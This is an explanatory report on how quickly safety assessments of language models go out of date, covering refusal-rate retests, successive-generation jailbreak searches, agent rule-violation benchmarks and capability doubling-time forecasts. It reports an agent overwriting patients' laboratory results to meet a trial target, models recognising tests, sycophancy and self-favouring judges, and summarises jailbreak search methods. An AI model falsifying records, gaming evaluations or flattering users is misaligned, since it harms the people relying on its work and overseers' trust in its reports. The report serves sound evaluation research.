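# How often safety assessments of language models must be repeated

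## What a safety assessment covers and how it goes out of date

A safety assessment of a language model is a set of tests, with a written report, that estimates how much harm the model could do or help someone to do. Developers assess their own models before release, and government institutes and independent groups also run assessments. An assessment round is one complete run of the tests on a named model, with its report. The report can stay in circulation for months or years, during which the model may be withdrawn, the product around it may change, users may find better ways to use the model, and the test questions may lose their value.

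A language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how developers build one in stages. During pre-training, which takes weeks or months, the developer feeds the model a huge amount of text, and an algorithm adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that set how strongly its internal units influence one another) when its predictions are wrong. The model learns whatever the text contains, including virology. In post-training, the developer adjusts the same weights using chosen examples and graded answers, to teach the model to be polite, for example, or to decline certain requests. Roughly, then, the model gets most of its knowledge from pre-training and learns how to behave in post-training, although Bengio and colleagues report that recent gains in ability have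 come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use.

A language model's training data can extend past the date up to which its knowledge is reliable. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's *Models overview* lists January 2026 as the end of the training data but August 2025 as the date up to which the model's knowledge is reliable. A test published in the autumn of 2025 could therefore be in the training data even though the model has little other knowledge of that autumn.

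### Snapshots, aliases and deployed systems

A snapshot is an identifiable version of a model that never changes after its developer makes it. An alias is a name that the provider can point to different snapshots over time. Programmers who build on a model call it by name through an API, which connects their software to the provider's, and that name can be a snapshot's own name or an alias. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that the company pointed its alias "chat-latest" to a different snapshot on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026. If an assessment report gives only that alias, readers can't tell which snapshot the testers used.

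Two model names can also look alike when only one of them is fixed to a single version. According to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated snapshot of that model, while "claude-sonnet-4-6" is itself a snapshot that Anthropic commits not to change.

Most people use a deployed system rather than a bare snapshot. A deployed system is the model together with its system prompt (standing instructions that the provider places ahead of the user's text), safety classifiers that block some questions or answers, routing that decides which model handles a request, tools and settings. Bengio and colleagues distinguish GPT-5, a model, from ChatGPT, a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing and web access. Anthropic acknowledges that changes to its router, classifiers or sampling logic occasionally produce minor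 differences in behaviour even when the weights stay the same. A silent update is a change to a deployed system's behaviour that the provider does not disclose publicly.

### What testers measure, and how

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers try to bring out its best performance. This effort, called elicitation, includes prompting, tools, extra computation and fine-tuning (further training on chosen examples). A behaviour evaluation measures what a model tends to do, such as refuse, deceive or flatter. Testers can also examine safeguards, the measures that limit harmful use, such as refusal training or a classifier that blocks answers. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review of evaluation methods, similarly distinguishes between capabilities, propensities and control. Its control category is narrower than safeguards in general, covering whether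 protective measures still work when the model itself tries to get round them.

A biology refusal test fits more than one of these categories, because it records behaviour but people read it as evidence about a safeguard. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes one built at SecureBio, a biosecurity group. It has 398 prompts that a model should refuse when an ordinary user sends them and 144 harmless ones that it should answer. The team ran every prompt ten times on each of 52 models, because a model's response to the same prompt can vary. Refusal rates on the 398 prompts ranged from 5.6% for DeepSeek-V3.1 to 96.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The scoring covers only whether the model supplied the substance of what the user wanted, not whether the answer was correct. The refusal rate therefore doesn't show whether a model has the relevant knowledge or whether its answers would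 help anyone.

Tests also take several forms. A question benchmark is a fixed list of questions with a marking scheme, such as WMDP-Bio, which has expert-written questions about hazardous biological knowledge. In an agent task, the model uses tools to work through many steps, as in ABC-Bench, which includes programming liquid-handling robots. In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get past the safeguards by any method they can find. In a trial with human users, some participants attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the difference between the two groups' results is the "uplift".

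CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, points out that each of these measures a stand-in for the risk itself, since testers do not carry out real biological attacks. Trials with people come closest to measuring the real risk, but they are slow and expensive, and differences between participants can hide the model's effect. Marshall and colleagues cite a randomised trial of novices doing virology-related laboratory work, published in February 2026. It found no statistically significant overall uplift, but so many participants in both groups failed to finish the whole workflow that the comparison lost much of its statistical power. The trial used models from mid-2025, so its result was already more than half a year out of date when it was published.

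### From January to December

Suppose that on 15 January 2026 a testing group puts 400 biology questions to ChatGPT, all of them questions that a chatbot ought to refuse. The group has selected GPT-5.2 Instant, and the chatbot declines 280 times, so the report gives a refusal rate of 70%. In December an official finds the report and writes in a briefing that ChatGPT refuses 70% of dangerous biology questions. (The test is imaginary. The product history that follows is real.)

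By December, the tested model has been replaced several times. OpenAI retired GPT-5.2 from ChatGPT on 12 June and moved existing chats to GPT-5.5, according to the release notes logged in Tech Dev Notes' *ChatGPT Web* (2026). GPT-6 arrived in ChatGPT on 7 October, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026) list GPT-6 Sol for the Plus, Pro, Business and Enterprise plans and GPT-6 Luna for Free and Go. To describe "ChatGPT", the official now needs at least two figures, one for each GPT-6 model, and the January report contains neither. The official also can't assume that newer models refuse more. In BioTIER, refusal rates for Google's Gemini models rose from roughly 9–12% in the 2.5 series to 45–54% in the 3.x series, but OpenAI's GPT-5.5 refused 67.2% in its first run, compared with 73.3% for the earlier GPT-5.4.

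A result can also go out of date when a developer changes a deployed system without renaming it. OpenAI gave GPT-5.2 Instant a new personality through its system prompt on 22 January, one week after the imaginary test, and updated the model again on 10 February, keeping the name both times. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe these as changes of tone, style and quality but give no figures for refusals, so a reader cannot tell whether the 70% result still held afterwards. If the group had instead tested GPT-5.2 Thinking on its "Extended" setting, the model would have had less thinking time than intended, because OpenAI had unintentionally cut it on 10 January and did not restore it until 4 February.

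Such changes can be large. On 2 July 2026, Marshall and colleagues retested four models they had first tested in May, using the same model names, prompts and grading.

| Model | Refused in May | Refused on 2 July |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| Grok 4.20 | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 94.9% | 95.0% |

The share of harmless prompts that the models answered changed by no more than about two percentage points, so a general shift in willingness to answer is an unlikely explanation. Gemini's change may have come from a filter at the API, which produced none of its refusals in May and almost all of them in July. Within weeks, an official relying on the May figures would have been too pessimistic about Gemini and too optimistic about GPT-5.5.

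An assessment can go out of date even if the snapshot doesn't change, because people learn to get more out of the model. Suppose someone discovers in March that GPT-5.2 will answer most of the 400 questions if the user spreads each request over several turns. Repeating the January test with the same wording on the same system would still give about 70%, even though the protection that figure seemed to show never existed. BioTIER has the same gap, because Marshall and colleagues did not test jailbreaks (prompts designed to defeat safeguards), multi-turn conversations, or languages other than English.

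Capability evaluations go out of date in the same way. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, warn that testers who elicit too weakly may conclude that a model cannot do something when it can. Grey and Segerie point out that tests can confirm a capability but cannot prove its absence. For a fixed snapshot, a demonstrated capability therefore stays demonstrated, while a failure to find one holds only until somebody finds a better method. Barnett and Thiergart suggest giving testers fine-tuning access and versions without safety training, while the public gets only a monitored API, so that testers stay ahead of likely misusers. For harm that a model might cause by acting on its own, there is no human attacker to stay ahead of, so testers would have to come close to the true limit of what the model can do. Barnett and Thiergart see no way at present to justify a claim that they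 have.

Finally, a result can expire because the test itself has become less reliable. Suppose the official's staff put the 400 old questions to GPT-6 Sol, which refuses 380 of them, or 95%. The safeguards may have improved, but if the testing group published its questions in January, the 95% may partly reflect contamination, the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in what a model was trained on or can look up. A developer could even have trained the model to refuse those exact questions. Marshall and colleagues held back some of their own prompts to detect such problems. The result may also reflect evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which can change how it behaves. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish test settings from real use.

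A test can also become too easy. A benchmark is saturated when the top models score so close to the maximum that their scores no longer distinguish them. The harmless half of BioTIER is already nearly saturated, with most of the 52 models answering more than 98% of the prompts.

### False, or true of a model out of use

Read strictly, the January report states only that GPT-5.2 Instant in ChatGPT refused 280 of 400 plainly worded questions on one day. That result will stay true unless there was a grading error, but the conclusions people draw from it can become outdated in different ways.

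"GPT-5.2 Instant refused 70% of these questions in January" is still true, but ChatGPT users can no longer reach that model. "ChatGPT refuses 70%" was a fair summary on 15 January but has had no support since the product changed. "GPT-5.2 keeps this information from the public" was always false, though this only became known in March. The official should treat these differently. The official can keep a true result about a retired model on file as a baseline, but still needs a test of its successor. The official should correct a false conclusion because people may have relied on it, and testing the newest model does not help people who made decisions in February.

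A model withdrawn from one product may still be in use elsewhere, so its retirement also needs checking. OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but left the API unchanged. After that date, findings about GPT-4o no longer applied to ChatGPT but still applied to software that other companies had built on the model. Models with downloadable weights may never go out of use, because their developers cannot recall the copies.

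OpenAI's *Deprecations* states that a model is no longer accessible after its shutdown date. From then on, outsiders cannot rerun a test to check an old result. The models used to mark answers can also be shut down. Marshall and colleagues had a jury of three commercial models, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, classify most of the answers. Once a provider shuts down any of the three, nobody can repeat that marking exactly.

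The official could have known about some of these changes in time. A model release is usually announced, so it can serve as a trigger, an event or measured change that obliges someone to test again. Nobody announces a silent update or a jailbreak that its finder keeps private. For those, a programme needs either its own measurements or a reassessment interval, the time between two assessment rounds that are scheduled by date.

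## Estimating how long findings last from one model to the next

Anyone who sets a reassessment interval needs some idea of how long a finding about one model stays true of the models that replace it. Queen and Zou (2026) tried to measure this in *The shelf life of LLM findings*. They reran the tests behind 50 widely cited claims about language models on 20 models from eight developers, released between July 2024 and September 2026. One claim came from Walters and Wilder, who asked ChatGPT in 2023 to write short literature reviews and found that 55% of the works it cited did not exist. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 rarely invented a reference when Queen and Zou gave them the same prompts.

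### What happened to 50 published claims

For each claim, Queen and Zou fitted a trend line showing how the effect changed with the models' release dates. They then worked out how much of the original effect was left:

relative effect size *e* = fitted effect on 30 September 2026 ÷ effect in the original paper

An *e* of 1 means the effect is as strong as it was in the paper, and 0 means it is gone. A claim counts as expired when *e* is 0.2 or less. For example, if a paper reported that models gave in to a user's objection in 50% of cases, the claim would expire once the trend line fell to 10%.

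By this rule, 22 of the 50 claims (44%) have expired. Another 17 (34%) have weakened, 8 (16%) persist and 3 (6%) have grown stronger.

Some safety claims have weakened or expired, while others have grown stronger. Of the eleven claims about deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), six have expired. For example, models have largely stopped abandoning a correct answer when a user challenges it. But they have become more likely to praise whatever the user prefers, so an assessor who tested only the first habit would wrongly report that sycophancy had almost disappeared. The claims that models are susceptible to jailbreaks and to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads, have weakened but not expired. Models have also largely stopped leaking private details from meeting summaries. When they act as judges, however, they favour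 their own output more than before. This matters for safety assessments because many, including BioTIER, use models to mark the answers.

Queen and Zou found that most of the claims had stopped holding or weakened substantially within 15 months of publication. Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, published in the Russian magazine TechInsider, that the expired claims lasted about 16 months on average. One of them, that models think too long about simple arithmetic, lasted about six weeks, while a stereotyped description of Black women as "resilient" lasted more than three years.

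The 16-month average understates how long a typical finding lasts, because it covers only the 22 claims that expired and not the 28 that haven't. Губайловский reports that about 60% of the weaknesses were still noticeable two years after publication, so the typical one survives in some form for more than two years. If claims expired at a constant rate, which is only a convenient assumption, 60% survival at 24 months would imply a half-life of 24 × ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.6, or about 33 months. The 15-month figure is shorter because it also counts claims that had only weakened.

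### Why these lifetimes don't transfer directly to safety results

A trend across 20 models is weak evidence about any one of them. Queen and Zou note that a claim can expire even if the effect remains strong in some individual models. Estimates for older claims also rely heavily on the trend lines. Some of the papers date from late 2022, but the oldest model in the panel is from July 2024. If a claim expired before then, its expiry date depends on the shape of the line and not on any model that Queen and Zou tested.

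The choice of claims probably makes findings look shorter-lived than they are. Developers have heard of the widely cited weaknesses and can train against the published examples. Most of the expired claims also describe capability failures, such as miscounting letters, getting sums wrong in bases other than ten, or missing a fact in the middle of a long document. Customers notice these failures, so developers had a commercial reason to fix them. The claims that still hold or have grown stronger mostly concern preferences and judgement, which are closer to what a behaviour evaluation measures.

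Well-known problems can still go unfixed, though. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o days after releasing it because users complained that the chatbot praised all their ideas, including harmful ones. Few failings of language models have had more publicity than this sycophancy, yet one form of it is among the three effects that have grown.

The expiry rule also declares claims expired too early for safety purposes, because it measures the remaining effect relative to the original one, while a safety assessor needs the current success rate. Suppose a jailbreak worked on 60% of attempts when first published and works on 12% now. Its relative effect size is 0.2, so the claim has expired. But if attempts succeed independently of one another, someone who tries ten times still has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once.

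Most of the claims that Queen and Zou examine describe faults, so it is usually good when one expires. The exception would be a claim that a model cannot do something dangerous, because its expiry would mean that a newer model can. That kind of claim describes a capability failure, as do most of the claims that expired.

### Newer models are not reliably safer

Although 78% of these well-known effects are weaker or gone, several studies that ran the same safety tests on successive models don't support assuming that a successor is at least as safe as the model it replaces.

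*Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations* (Mitra, 2026) compares four generations of Gemma, Google's family of models with downloadable weights. Mitra ran an automated search for prompts that would draw a harmful answer from each model, repeating it three times per model from different random starting points. Another language model judged the answers. Mitra counted an attempt as successful only if the model did not refuse and the answer was harmful.

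| Model | Release | Harmful-success rate (mean of three runs) | Standard deviation (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1 | 2024 | 21.3% | 3.7 |
| Gemma 2 | 2024 | 19.0% | 10.6 |
| Gemma 3 | 2025 | 33.7% | 1.3 |
| Gemma 4 | 2026 | 12.3% | 4.2 |

Gemma 3 was more vulnerable than both its predecessor and its successor, and its lowest run (32.9%) was above the highest run of either (30.6% for Gemma 2 and 14.8% for Gemma 4). Mitra does not claim statistical significance, because three runs per model are too few to establish it. Six results can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and 2 of these separate the results completely, so the smallest possible *p*-value is 0.10. Gemma 3 also did worst in a simpler test with 400 plain harmful requests and no search, at 11.3% against 5.2% for Gemma 2 and 4.6% for Gemma 4, which gives the pattern some support.

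The changes also varied widely by topic, which the overall rates don't show. In cybercrime, the success rate went from 47% for Gemma 2 to 83% for Gemma 3 and then to 2% for Gemma 4. In misinformation, it went from 17% to 80% and then to 53%, so Gemma 4 was less safe than Gemma 2 on this topic even though it was the safest generation overall. The figures for single topics are less reliable than the totals, however. When Mitra had a larger model check 46 answers that the judge had marked harmful, the larger model agreed on only 34.

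Mitra's most useful result for planning is that prompts the search had developed against one generation rarely worked on another, with success rates between 1.4% and 7.9%. A team that had collected its attacks on Gemma 2 and only replayed them on Gemma 3 would have concluded that the new model was very robust, because replayed attacks from the other generations succeeded against Gemma 3 only 4.5% to 6.7% of the time. A fresh search succeeded 33.7% of the time, at least five times as often.

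Gemma is one family, and its models grew from 7 billion to 31 billion parameters over the period, so Mitra can't separate the effect of a new generation from that of a larger model. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025) covers more developers and a different kind of behaviour. Its benchmark, ODCV-Bench, places a model in an isolated computer environment and gives it a task with a performance target that it can't reach honestly. In one of the 40 scenarios, the model has to invite at least 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 of the 55 on file are eligible. One model overwrote the other 25 patients' laboratory results so that they qualified.

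Each scenario comes in two wordings, one that demands the target and one that only makes it attractive, which gives up to 80 runs per model. Four language models grade each run from 0 to 5, though none grades its own runs, and a median score of 3 or more counts as a violation. The current version of the paper includes nine pairs of models, each a 2025 model and a successor from the same product family.

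| Older and newer model | Violations, older | Violations, newer | Change in rate clear of sampling noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0% | 62.8% | Yes |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3% | 21.2% | Yes |
| Qwen 3-30B and 3.6-27B | 39.2% | 43.8% | No |
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5% | 33.8% | No |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3% | 0.0% | No |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4% | 25.0% | No |
| MiniMax M2 and M2.7 | 42.5% | 35.9% | No |
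| Qwen 3-Max and 3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4% | 28.8% | No |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6% | 43.8% | No |

The violation rate fell in five pairs and rose in four, but only two of these changes are too large to attribute to sampling noise, and both are increases. Severity, the average grade across all runs, fell by more than noise would explain for GLM, MiniMax and Gemini. Successors are therefore sometimes safer, but a buyer can't assume so. GPT-5.1 broke the rules in about one run in sixteen, and GPT-5.5 did so in about one in five.

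These rates are better suited to comparing versions, since the same judges graded both models in a pair on the same scenarios. They don't estimate how often agents misbehave in real use, because Li and colleagues wrote the scenarios to provoke violations and no human checked the grades.

A good score on one kind of safety test doesn't predict a good score on another. In May, Grok 4.20 refused more of BioTIER's dangerous biology prompts than GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro did, yet it had the highest violation rate of the 12 current models Li and colleagues tested.

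In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran five benchmarks of truthfulness, fairness and safety on three successive generations of four open model lines (Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma). Scores moved by an average of 8.0 percentage points from one generation to the next, compared with about 2.2 points expected from chance alone. This gives an idea of how large the error might be if an old score were reused for a newer model. The newer model scored worse in 19 of the 40 comparisons. The largest drop in truthfulness was from 51.3% for Qwen2 to 24.7% for Qwen2.5.

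All of these models have 12 billion parameters or fewer, and Fan and colleagues used non-standard versions of four of the five benchmarks, so the 8-point figure may not apply to the largest commercial models. Still, the result suggests that a thin margin is risky. If an organisation requires a score of 70 and the old model got 75, a drop of the typical 8 points would leave its successor at 67.

### How quickly models are replaced

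Findings may need rechecking sooner when new models replace old ones quickly. *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science* (Trišović, 2026) measures this turnover by tracking which models scientists use. Trišović traced 62 models through more than 108,000 papers that cited them and separated the papers that used a model in their methods from those that only mentioned it. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and then declines. Trišović defines a model's lifespan as the time during which its use stays above half of its peak.

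Each later release year goes with a 27% shorter time to peak use and a 23% shorter lifespan. At that rate, a model released three years after another would have a lifespan about 46% as long (0.77³). Models released in 2019 reached their peak after about four years, and those released in 2023 after about a year and a half. The sample includes only models with at least three years of recorded use up to the end of 2025, which excludes models released in 2024 or later, so extending the trend to them is a guess. The sample also tracks use by scientists, and a model that researchers have dropped can still be running in a hospital's software.

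Publication adds further delay. *When Technology Outruns Science* (Gabashvili, 2026) examined 1,845 publications that evaluated language models, many of them about health care, and calculated the age of the newest model in each. The median age was 15.6 months. Of the 2026 publications with an identifiable successor model, 97% appeared after the successor's release.

Faster peer review would remove only part of the delay between a model's release and the publication of findings about it. For journal articles with known dates, the newest model was a median of 299 days old when the journal received the manuscript, and publication took another 137 days. Preprints, which authors post without waiting for review, had a median model age of 218 days. A successor's existence doesn't make a paper wrong, as Gabashvili points out, but readers usually learn about a model after its developer has released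 a newer one.

In *The Shelf Life of LLM findings*, a commentary on Queen and Zou, Turner (2026) gives the example of a paper published in *PLOS One* in April 2026, which reported that doctoral students consistently outperformed generative AI on certain kinds of exam question. All the AI answers came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI had removed from ChatGPT two months earlier. The paper acknowledges this limitation, and its result may well be right about GPT-4o, but a university could not have used it to decide how to examine students that spring.

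This delay affects how to read the lifetimes in Queen and Zou's study, which start at a paper's publication, when the newest model in it may already be more than a year old. Safety reports that a developer publishes with a model avoid most of this delay, but independent assessments often don't. By the time an outside group's results appear in a journal, few people may still use the model they describe.

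Between late June and late November 2026, OpenAI's "chat-latest" alias moved to a different snapshot every 51 days on average. At that pace, the alias would change about nine times in the 474 days that Gabashvili found between a model's release and a typical publication. Developers can choose to slow down, and on 30 November Anthropic announced a pause on general releases of new advanced models. While the pause lasts, results on Anthropic's current models should stay relevant for longer. But the pause doesn't slow other developers, and by itself it doesn't rule out changes to the system around a model already in service.

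### What to carry over and what to measure again

Some findings still hold after a change of model because they are mainly about people and procedures. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026) uses the term "claim currency" for how well the evidence still supports a conclusion after models, tools or surrounding systems have changed. A single release can make a ranking of models by capability out of date. A finding about how far students trust a chatbot, or how a clinic fits one into its work, may stay informative for much longer. In a safety assessment, a comparable finding would be how often staff check a model's advice before acting on it. Even findings like these need to be rechecked if the new model is much more persuasive or much more accurate.

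The test materials also carry over, provided that nobody has leaked them. An old score, such as the 70% refusal rate in the January example, has to be measured again when a successor arrives. Adjusting it by the average change in another study is unreliable, since Fan and colleagues found that scores rose and fell in nearly equal numbers. The same applies to violation rates in agent tasks, rankings of one developer's model against another's, and jailbreak resistance scores.

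Rerunning old attacks on the new model can reveal a real weakness with almost no effort. But the team learns very little if they all fail, because Mitra's replayed attacks failed even against the most vulnerable Gemma model. To claim that the new model resists attack, the team therefore needs to run a new search, with about as much effort as it spent on the old model.

Between the successor's release and the first new results, a cautious default is to assume that bad findings still hold and good ones have lapsed. If an old model helped with something dangerous, its successor probably can too, unless someone shows otherwise, whereas an old model's refusals are weak evidence that the new one will refuse. This default will often overstate the newer model's weaknesses, since most of those in Queen and Zou's sample did fade, but the next assessment round can remove any unnecessary precautions.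 Relying on a safeguard that no longer works, by contrast, leaves users exposed, possibly without anyone noticing.

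## Estimating when a finding of no dangerous capability lapses

Assessors often conclude that a model is below a danger threshold, for example because it can't yet give serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. Assuming that this conclusion lapses whenever a successor appears is cautious, but it gives planners no advance warning. How long the conclusion holds for the tested snapshot depends on how much more capability people can get out of the same weights. For the developer's next model, it depends on how far below the threshold the tested one was and how fast capability is growing.

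### More from the same weights

Users of a model snapshot can write better prompts, connect new tools, let the model work for longer, or build a better scaffold (the software that passes a model's output to its tools and returns the results). OpenAI's policy on severe risks, the *Preparedness Framework*, therefore treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post in the newsletter AI Lab Watch, quotes this line and objects that the whole point of such tests is to find an upper bound. The objection is fair, since failing to find a capability does not rule it out. To support a finding that a model is below a danger threshold, a tester has to leave room for what better elicitation might add.

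The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has measured how much a model's results improve when it can use more tokens (the word fragments in which it reads and writes). The standard tests in AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* limit a model to 2.5 million tokens per task. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six longest tasks on every attempt within that limit, and all six on every attempt without it. AISI allows up to 100 million tokens in its larger simulated attacks and thinks performance would probably keep improving beyond that. Recent models benefit most from more tokens, so a limit that hardly affected an older model's results may hide much of what a newer one can do.

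Changing the scaffold has had a smaller and less consistent effect. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, expresses ability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in human expert time, at which METR predicts a model will succeed half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, 2026) compares five models on the same tasks with old and new scaffolds. GPT-4o's horizon was 9.2 minutes with the old scaffold and 6.0 with the new one, and o3's was 94 minutes with the old and 78 with the new. Both models did significantly better with the old scaffold, but the other three showed no clear difference, and the gap almost disappeared on a larger set of tasks. Neither scaffold was an all-out attempt to maximize performance, so these figures don't show how much a determined user could improve it.

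Developers can also improve a model without changing its name. AISI had already reported on one checkpoint (a version saved during training) of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview when it received a newer one. The newer checkpoint completed "Cooling Tower", a simulated network attack that no model had solved before, in 3 of 10 attempts. This gain came from different weights rather than better elicitation, but a finding of no dangerous capability recorded under the name "Claude Mythos Preview" would still have lapsed.

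These comparisons show that a finding of no dangerous capability can lapse even when the model's weights stay the same. They don't provide a rate, because none of them followed one snapshot for a year or more while its users learned to work with it. The evidence on successive models is better.

### How fast successors improve

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how the group measures a time horizon. Skilled professionals attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and METR averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits a curve showing how the model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and finds the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person about two hours, though the model usually finishes them several times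 faster.

METR's fit as of October 2026 gives a doubling time of about 129 days (95% confidence interval 104 to 158 days) for models released since 2023, according to Metavert's reference page *METR Benchmarking*. The estimate depends heavily on the period chosen. In January, METR's estimate was 196 days for models released since 2019 but 89 days for those released since 2024.

AISI measures cyber tasks in a similar way but requires 80% success and keeps the limit of 2.5 million tokens. It estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at cyber tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that this task length doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, its estimate for models since late 2024 was 4.7 months, and leaving out any single model gave estimates between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either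 trend predicted, and AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend.

Both estimates are weakest for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In January, METR had human completion times for only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more and relied on estimates for the rest. It considers any horizon above 16 hours unreliable when measured with these tasks. Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the runs scored as successes on tasks longer than eight hours. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks but could not put an upper bound on what the model can do.

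*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which METR published on 20 November, reports new measurements that include much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but models remain weaker where success depends on judgement. When METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, for instance, its staff considered none of the results useful. A doubling time measured on tasks that a computer can mark may therefore be too short for a danger that depends on open-ended work.

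### From a doubling time to a date

Let *C* be the capability of the latest tested model, *M* the danger threshold on the same scale, and *D* the doubling time in months. If the trend continues, capability after *t* months is *C* × 2^(*t*/*D*). It reaches *M* when

*t* = *D* × log₂(*M*/*C*)

The logarithm is the number of doublings left. A developer also needs time to test the next model and to prepare safeguards, so the usable lead time is shorter:

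lead time = *D* × log₂(*M*/*C*) − time needed to test and act

Suppose that on 1 January a model's capability is a quarter of the threshold and doubles every four months. It would then reach the threshold after two doublings, on 1 September. If testing and preparation take three months, work has to start by 1 June. That is the latest safe start according to the trend, but an earlier one may be better once costs are compared.

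Testing could leave most of those three months for strengthening safeguards and security. METR says measuring a time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks. For Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days of access and based its assessment mainly on information that Anthropic supplied.

Capability rises in steps, one for each new model, so the planner should compare the lead time with the developer's release schedule. In the example, a successor released on 1 May would be expected to reach half the threshold, and one released on 1 September would be expected to reach the full threshold. METR's published trend uses public models, but if the danger comes from a developer's own use of a model, the relevant date is when staff start using it, which can be well before release.

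### How the estimate can go wrong

The same two doublings give very different dates depending on which doubling time the planner uses.

| Estimate of the doubling time | Months per doubling | Months until threshold, from a quarter of it | Lead time after three months' work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber tasks, as estimated in November 2025 | 8.0 | 16.0 | 13.0 |
| Cyber tasks, as estimated in February 2026 | 4.7 | 9.4 | 6.4 |
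| Software tasks, models since 2023 | 4.2 | 8.5 | 5.5 |
| Software tasks, models since 2024 | 2.9 | 5.8 | 2.8 |

A planner who relied on AISI's first cyber estimate would have expected 13 months of lead time, then learned three months later that the figure should have been about six. The trend can also speed up after the planner has measured it. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR estimated in November that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. If progress on a dangerous capability sped up by the same factor, a doubling time of four months would fall to two, and the lead time in the example would fall from five months to one.

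Errors in *C* matter as much. Underestimating a model's capability by half puts the estimate off by one full doubling, whether the cause is weak elicitation or a poor sample of tasks. METR's January estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 was 320 minutes, with an interval from 170 to 729. The upper end is 2.3 times the central estimate, or 1.2 doublings. With a four-month doubling time, that is nearly five months, almost the whole lead time in the example. When METR revised its tasks and moved to new testing software, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, although GPT-5 had not changed.

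Progress also does not follow the smooth curve. The post *I underestimated AI capabilities again* describes a forecast that the best time horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of 2026. Early that year, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, more than double its estimate for Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released two and a half months before. *Over eight months of progress in two* finds an even larger jump with Claude Mythos Preview. The jump may be temporary, because Anthropic may have trained that model with unusually much computation, but even a temporary jump can take a model past a threshold. In the example, eight months of progress in two months would reach the threshold before anyone could finish three months of testing and preparation.

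The errors described so far mostly make the estimated date too late, but a benchmark can also make a model look closer to a dangerous capability than it is. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with the length of tasks that models complete in real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. A factor of 33 is about five doublings, or 20 months if the horizon doubles every four months. A planner who takes *C* from a benchmark must therefore set *M* on that benchmark too, rather than in terms of real work.

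The formula can't currently be used for biology, because developers mostly define the danger in words. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) collects the definitions. OpenAI's threshold is "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices, Microsoft's is "meaningful uplift", and Anthropic's is the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical training. None of these gives a number for *M*, and *C* has no agreed unit. If a model's score on a virology quiz rises from 40% to 80%, nobody knows whether the help it could give an attacker has also doubled.

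Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, argues that the problem applies to AI capability in general. Calling progress exponential requires a scale on which each unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree Celsius does for temperature, and Lewis finds no such scale. The lead-time formula can work without such a scale if the threshold is a point on the scale being measured and growth on that scale stays steady. Cyber assessors could meet the first condition by choosing a task length that worries them, though they would still have to argue that this length marks a real danger. Biology assessors could list the laboratory and planning steps that a novice would need help with and record which ones each new model masters. That would show whether models are getting closer to the threshold, but not when they will reach it.

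### Anthropic's "not yet"

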